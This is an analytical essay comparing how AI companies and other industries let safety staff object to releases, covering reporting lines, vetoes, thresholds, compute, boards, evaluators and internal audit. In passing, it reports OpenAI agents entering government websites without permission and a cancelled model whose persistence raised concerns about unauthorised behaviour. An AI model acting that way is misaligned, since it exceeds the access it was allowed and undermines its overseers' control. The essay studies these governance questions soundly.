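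In early 2026, a former xAI employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. By this account, people survived at xAI by keeping quiet. However, these sources are anonymous, and Norman Mu, who led the safety team, credited it in a farewell post with xAI's first risk management framework and first model cards.

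In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thezvi paraphrases Musk as replying that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job. Musk is partly right, since three people can't check everything that hundreds of engineers build. But an engineer with a feature to ship has little time to look for reasons not to ship it, and xAI itself started recruiting more safety staff after the scandal. A weak safety team explains xAI's quiet year better than agreement between staff and executives does.

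### Who safety staff report to

A manager who controls a tester's pay and promotion can discourage objections without forbidding them. The risk is greater if the manager is also responsible for finishing the model. At xAI, co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety until he left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

Devin Kim, an engineer who led work on research tools for Grok, alleges in a lawsuit that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to xAI's leaders on safety. He says Ba defied Musk's instructions to test properly, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which republished a Reuters report. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* also reports his allegation that Ba tried to avoid safety tests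 that the EU required for a coding model. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Kim also testified at a New York City Council hearing about Grok's risks and his dismissal, as Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety*.

Kim's account and The Verge's imply different remedies. If Ba was defying Musk, a separate reporting line would have let Kim's warning reach someone willing to act on it. The same reporting line would probably have changed nothing if Musk himself wanted fewer restrictions, though he would have received the warning sooner.

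Boeing provides better evidence about reporting lines, because investigators obtained the company's own survey. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some Boeing employees certify on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet the rules. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, who reported to it directly, but under the newer system Boeing selects and manages them. In 2016, while Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, 39% of those who answered its survey said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published these figures in its 2020 report on the aircraft, after two crashes killed 346 people.

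Boeing later changed how it managed these engineers to make them more independent. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that the change had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is sent home when work is short, so a new reporting line does little for engineers whose old managers still influence their pay.

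The survey doesn't show how much of the pressure came from the reporting line, because nobody asked the same questions of a comparable group that reported to the FAA. Boeing's engineers also had detailed federal rules to cite and a regulator that could ground the aircraft. An AI tester often has to argue about what the standard should be before she can argue that the model fails it, so the same reporting line may leave her more exposed to pressure.

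Separating safety reviewers from product teams isn't enough to protect their recommendations. At Google, Jen Gennai led a group that reviewed other teams' products, and she removed her own reviewers' recommendation to stop Bard's release.

### The power to stop a release

Before NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, engineers asked for images of the damage that foam had done to its wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that year that NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programme they were supposed to check. Managers had also expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

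The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every request to waive one. NASA's headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a group that sets the thresholds and alone can grant exceptions, with a budget that doesn't depend on the product team.

One of the board's models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. In the six decades since, it has lost one, the Scorpion, which the programme had not certified. The Navy also improved its designs, materials and record-keeping, so independence can't be the only reason for the drop in losses.

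NASA adopted a version of the board's proposal and soon used it. In June 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery because of the danger from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would squeeze later flights into too little time. Discovery flew and returned safely.

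The two officials' independence did not prevent the conflict or stop the launch. But Griffin knew exactly which objections he was overruling and explained his reasons publicly beforehand.

A full veto would be stronger, but it would also shift the pressure from the executive to whoever holds the veto, as happened to Boeing's engineers. None of the three companies' frameworks gives ordinary safety staff a veto, though Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision.

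The comparison with NASA is flawed. The shuttle had no competitor about to launch the following week. Its failures killed its crew in public, while an AI model may harm strangers who never learn the cause. Jonas Schuett, of the think tank GovAI, points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI also lacks mature methods for assessing risk. An independent authority can't enforce technical requirements that nobody knows how to write.

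### Thresholds fixed in advance

Executives and safety staff can agree on a threshold more easily before they know which launch it will delay. The best evidence that agreeing on thresholds in advance works in an AI company is that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development of its Astra model when the model approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A safety threshold can turn an argument about whether to launch a model into one about whether the model has crossed the threshold, as happened with the tests of GPT-4o's persuasion. If the result is inconvenient, executives can change or reinterpret the threshold. A company also can't set thresholds for faults it hasn't thought of. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, so its testers had only their impressions to weigh against good scores.

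### Computing power and the survival of teams

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. The report supports the complaint Jan Leike made when he resigned that month. Altman's reply to him did not mention the 20%.

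Sources disagreed about what the promise meant, and even under a generous reading the team would have received less than the promise seemed to offer. If OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly over four years, the team would have received 5% of the 2023 total each year. If the company used that whole total in the first year and its use of computing power doubled annually, OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share fell to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

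Safety staff who have to request every block of computing time can lose an argument because they never get the results they need to make their case. A fixed share of the lab's current computing power would protect them better than a share of an old total. A lab can also make safety work a condition of each training run. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI accepted an overhead of about 20% to monitor its models' reasoning. When a run needs its monitors in order to start, executives can't quietly divert the monitors' computing power to other work.

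OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, within days of the team leaders' resignations, and said it would spread the work across its research groups. That October it closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to work independently. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon afterwards. She testified in Musk v. Altman that OpenAI had shifted from research towards products during her time there.

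Closing a team separates people who know one another's evidence and can object together. Spreading them among product groups lets them hear about plans earlier, but may leave them reporting to managers who have launch dates to meet. There is little evidence that closures make launches more dangerous. Neither of the teams OpenAI closed was responsible for approving releases, so closing them removed no step from the process, and the company was still able to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra two years later.

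### Shares and stock listings

Many AI employees receive part of their pay in shares, which discourages them from objecting to a release mainly by increasing what they could lose by angering a manager. The shares give them only a small direct reason to oppose delays. If a delay lowers the company's value by 1%, a tester with $2 million in shares loses $20,000, far less than she would lose if she lost her job for objecting.

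Owning shares gives staff a common interest in the company's stability. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, employees were waiting for a share sale that would value the company at about $86 billion. The sale gave them a financial reason to demand his return, although many probably also thought the directors were wrong.

A stock listing lets employees sell their shares, so they can afford to resign. This makes a threat to leave more credible, but it may also mean that critics leave. A listing also forces a company to publish more about its risks. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned listing in June 2026, when bad publicity could have been especially expensive. SpaceX had disclosed that xAI's models made 10 billion images a month, but not that much of the output was adult content, according to Herald Corp.

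Investors don't necessarily punish caution, since Anthropic's shares rose on the morning it announced its waiting period for new models. But no study seems to have compared safety decisions at AI companies before and after the companies went public.

### Boards, trusts and outside evaluators

Directors can replace a chief executive, but most work part-time and depend on executives for information. In 2023, OpenAI's directors learned of the unapproved test in India from an employee rather than from executives, and more legal power would not have made them better informed.

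Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose some of the company's directors, but Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A company's legal status can also change. xAI began as a benefit corporation, which has to consider the public good as well as profit, and dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it. There seems to be no public case in which the trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee blocked a launch that executives wanted.

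An unusually good experiment on outside evaluators comes from another industry. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some of 473 plants to a different system, in which the plants no longer chose their auditors, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of the measurements.

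Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, the improvement almost certainly came from the new system and not from differences between the plants.

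Testing at AI companies mostly resembles Gujarat's old system, because the companies choose who tests their models and how much access the testers get. OpenAI narrowed the scope of Apollo Research's study while it was under way. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with access similar to employees', and a White House accord recommends similar steps for the industry. Better access would help evaluators find faults, but they would still have a reason to keep the company happy unless someone else chose and paid them. Evaluating a model is also harder than measuring smoke, so a second team might disagree with the first even if both were honest.

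### Four times a lab waited

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to run more safety tests and partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set off that race when it released ChatGPT in November, and Claude came out the following March. Anthropic could wait because it was small, had no product to defend and had founders who wanted to wait. By doing so, it lost the chance to launch the first famous chatbot. Amodei writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The delay postponed the race by a few months, but only a company with patient investors could have afforded it.

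OpenAI also spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before releasing GPT-4, as Schuett notes. Waiting was easier because no rival had released anything as good and OpenAI could launch ChatGPT on an older model in the meantime. But Microsoft had already given GPT-4 to Bing users before that release.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, over concerns researchers raised during internal tests, is the clearest case of staff objections stopping a product (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model wrote better than its predecessors and could finish harder tasks without help, so the company gave up a real improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays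 latest model over security concerns*).

Three circumstances made this decision easier. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so customers did not have to leave. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. AI executives were also due at the White House the next day, so a reckless launch would have been embarrassing. These circumstances don't make the researchers' concerns less important, but the concerns might have carried less weight without them.

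Several academics welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI's model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the company hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

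Anthropic's postponed training run is different because the delay came before the model existed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks used up almost half of it. The company probably lost less than that, because OpenAI had put its own largest run on hold. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety projects from the teams that train and run its models. The company therefore gave up some of their research as well as time.

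In all four cases, the leaders chose or agreed to wait, and no outside body or internal veto is known to have forced them. Each company also had something that reduced the commercial risk of waiting, such as a product already on sale, a rival that was behind or investors who weren't yet demanding revenue. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if safety staff wanted an expensive delay that the chief executive opposed.

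### Schuett's case for internal audit

Directors need someone inside the company who can check what executives tell them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes borrowing a system common in banking. The researchers and product managers who create a risk are the first line of defence and have to manage it. The second line, made up of specialists in risk, law and compliance, helps and challenges the product teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports directly to the board.

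For example, Heron's product team might run 300 attempts to extract a toxin recipe when the plan called for 3,000. The risk officer might see that none succeeded and report a low risk to the directors. An internal auditor would compare the test logs with the plan and tell the directors that the risk officer's conclusion rested on a tenth of the planned attempts. The auditor can judge whether the company has good grounds for calling Heron safe without having to determine whether it is dangerous.

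Schuett suggests that auditors could also attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, check whether the company follows its safety framework, and take reports from whistleblowers. An engineer could tell an auditor about a dangerous model without risking a leak, since both work for the same company. This would help the company settle conflicts while keeping more of them private. Outsiders might then see as few conflicts at a lab with good auditors as they saw at xAI in 2025.

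In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation used it. However, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit on its own does. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk.

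Critics also argue that the system gives false security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In an invented example, if each of three lines independently catches 70% of serious faults, only about 3% get past all three. If each line is less careful because it relies on the others, and catches only 40%, about 22% get through. That is slightly more than the 20% missed by a single careful reviewer who catches 80%.

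Schuett concedes three other weaknesses of internal audit. Audits cause friction and could have delayed GPT-4 by further weeks or months. Senior managers can influence auditors informally, regardless of formal reporting lines. The results also depend on the individuals involved, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. He thinks outside auditors should complement the internal ones, and that the law may eventually have to require internal audit because managers have little reason to invite scrutiny.

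*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a December 2025 paper, covers practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they can check without slowing work down. It also argues that internal audit could help companies meet the EU's code of practice. Internal audit seems most useful where directors are willing to act but poorly informed, as at OpenAI in 2023. It would have helped much less at xAI if the person in charge was the one who wanted fewer safeguards.

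### How strong the evidence is

In the table, "strong" means a controlled experiment, "moderate" means official investigations, company surveys or a well-documented decision, and "weak" means disputed accounts, isolated cases or plausible argument. No feature has strong evidence from AI companies themselves.

| Feature | Evidence from other industries | Evidence from AI companies | Most likely effect |
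|---|---|---|---|
| Enough safety staff | Not assessed | Weak: xAI's small team | More conflict, and more of it public |
| Reporting line separate from the product | Moderate: Boeing's survey and the 2024 panel | Weak: Kim's allegations | Objections reach the top undistorted |
| Independent power to stop a release | Moderate: Columbia and the Navy's submarines | None | Executives have to overrule staff openly |
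| Thresholds fixed in advance | Moderate: the Navy's certification | Moderate: Astra slowed, but companies have changed other thresholds | Fewer disputes about principle, more about measurement |
| Guaranteed computing power | Weak: the Columbia board's argument for independent funding | Weak: Superalignment's unmet promise | Staff can produce evidence for their objections |
| Lasting safety teams | Not assessed | Weak: closures at OpenAI, with no measured effect on launches | Staff find it easier to object together |
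| Staff shares and stock listings | Not assessed | Weak and mixed | Shares discourage objections; a listing makes it easier to leave |
| Boards and trusts | Weak | Weak: no known case of a blocked launch | Little, unless directors have their own information |
| Outside evaluators | Strong, if the company neither chooses nor pays them: Gujarat | Weak: companies still control access | Fewer false assurances |
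| Internal audit | Weak: mostly surveys of perceptions | None | Better-informed directors, fewer public disputes |
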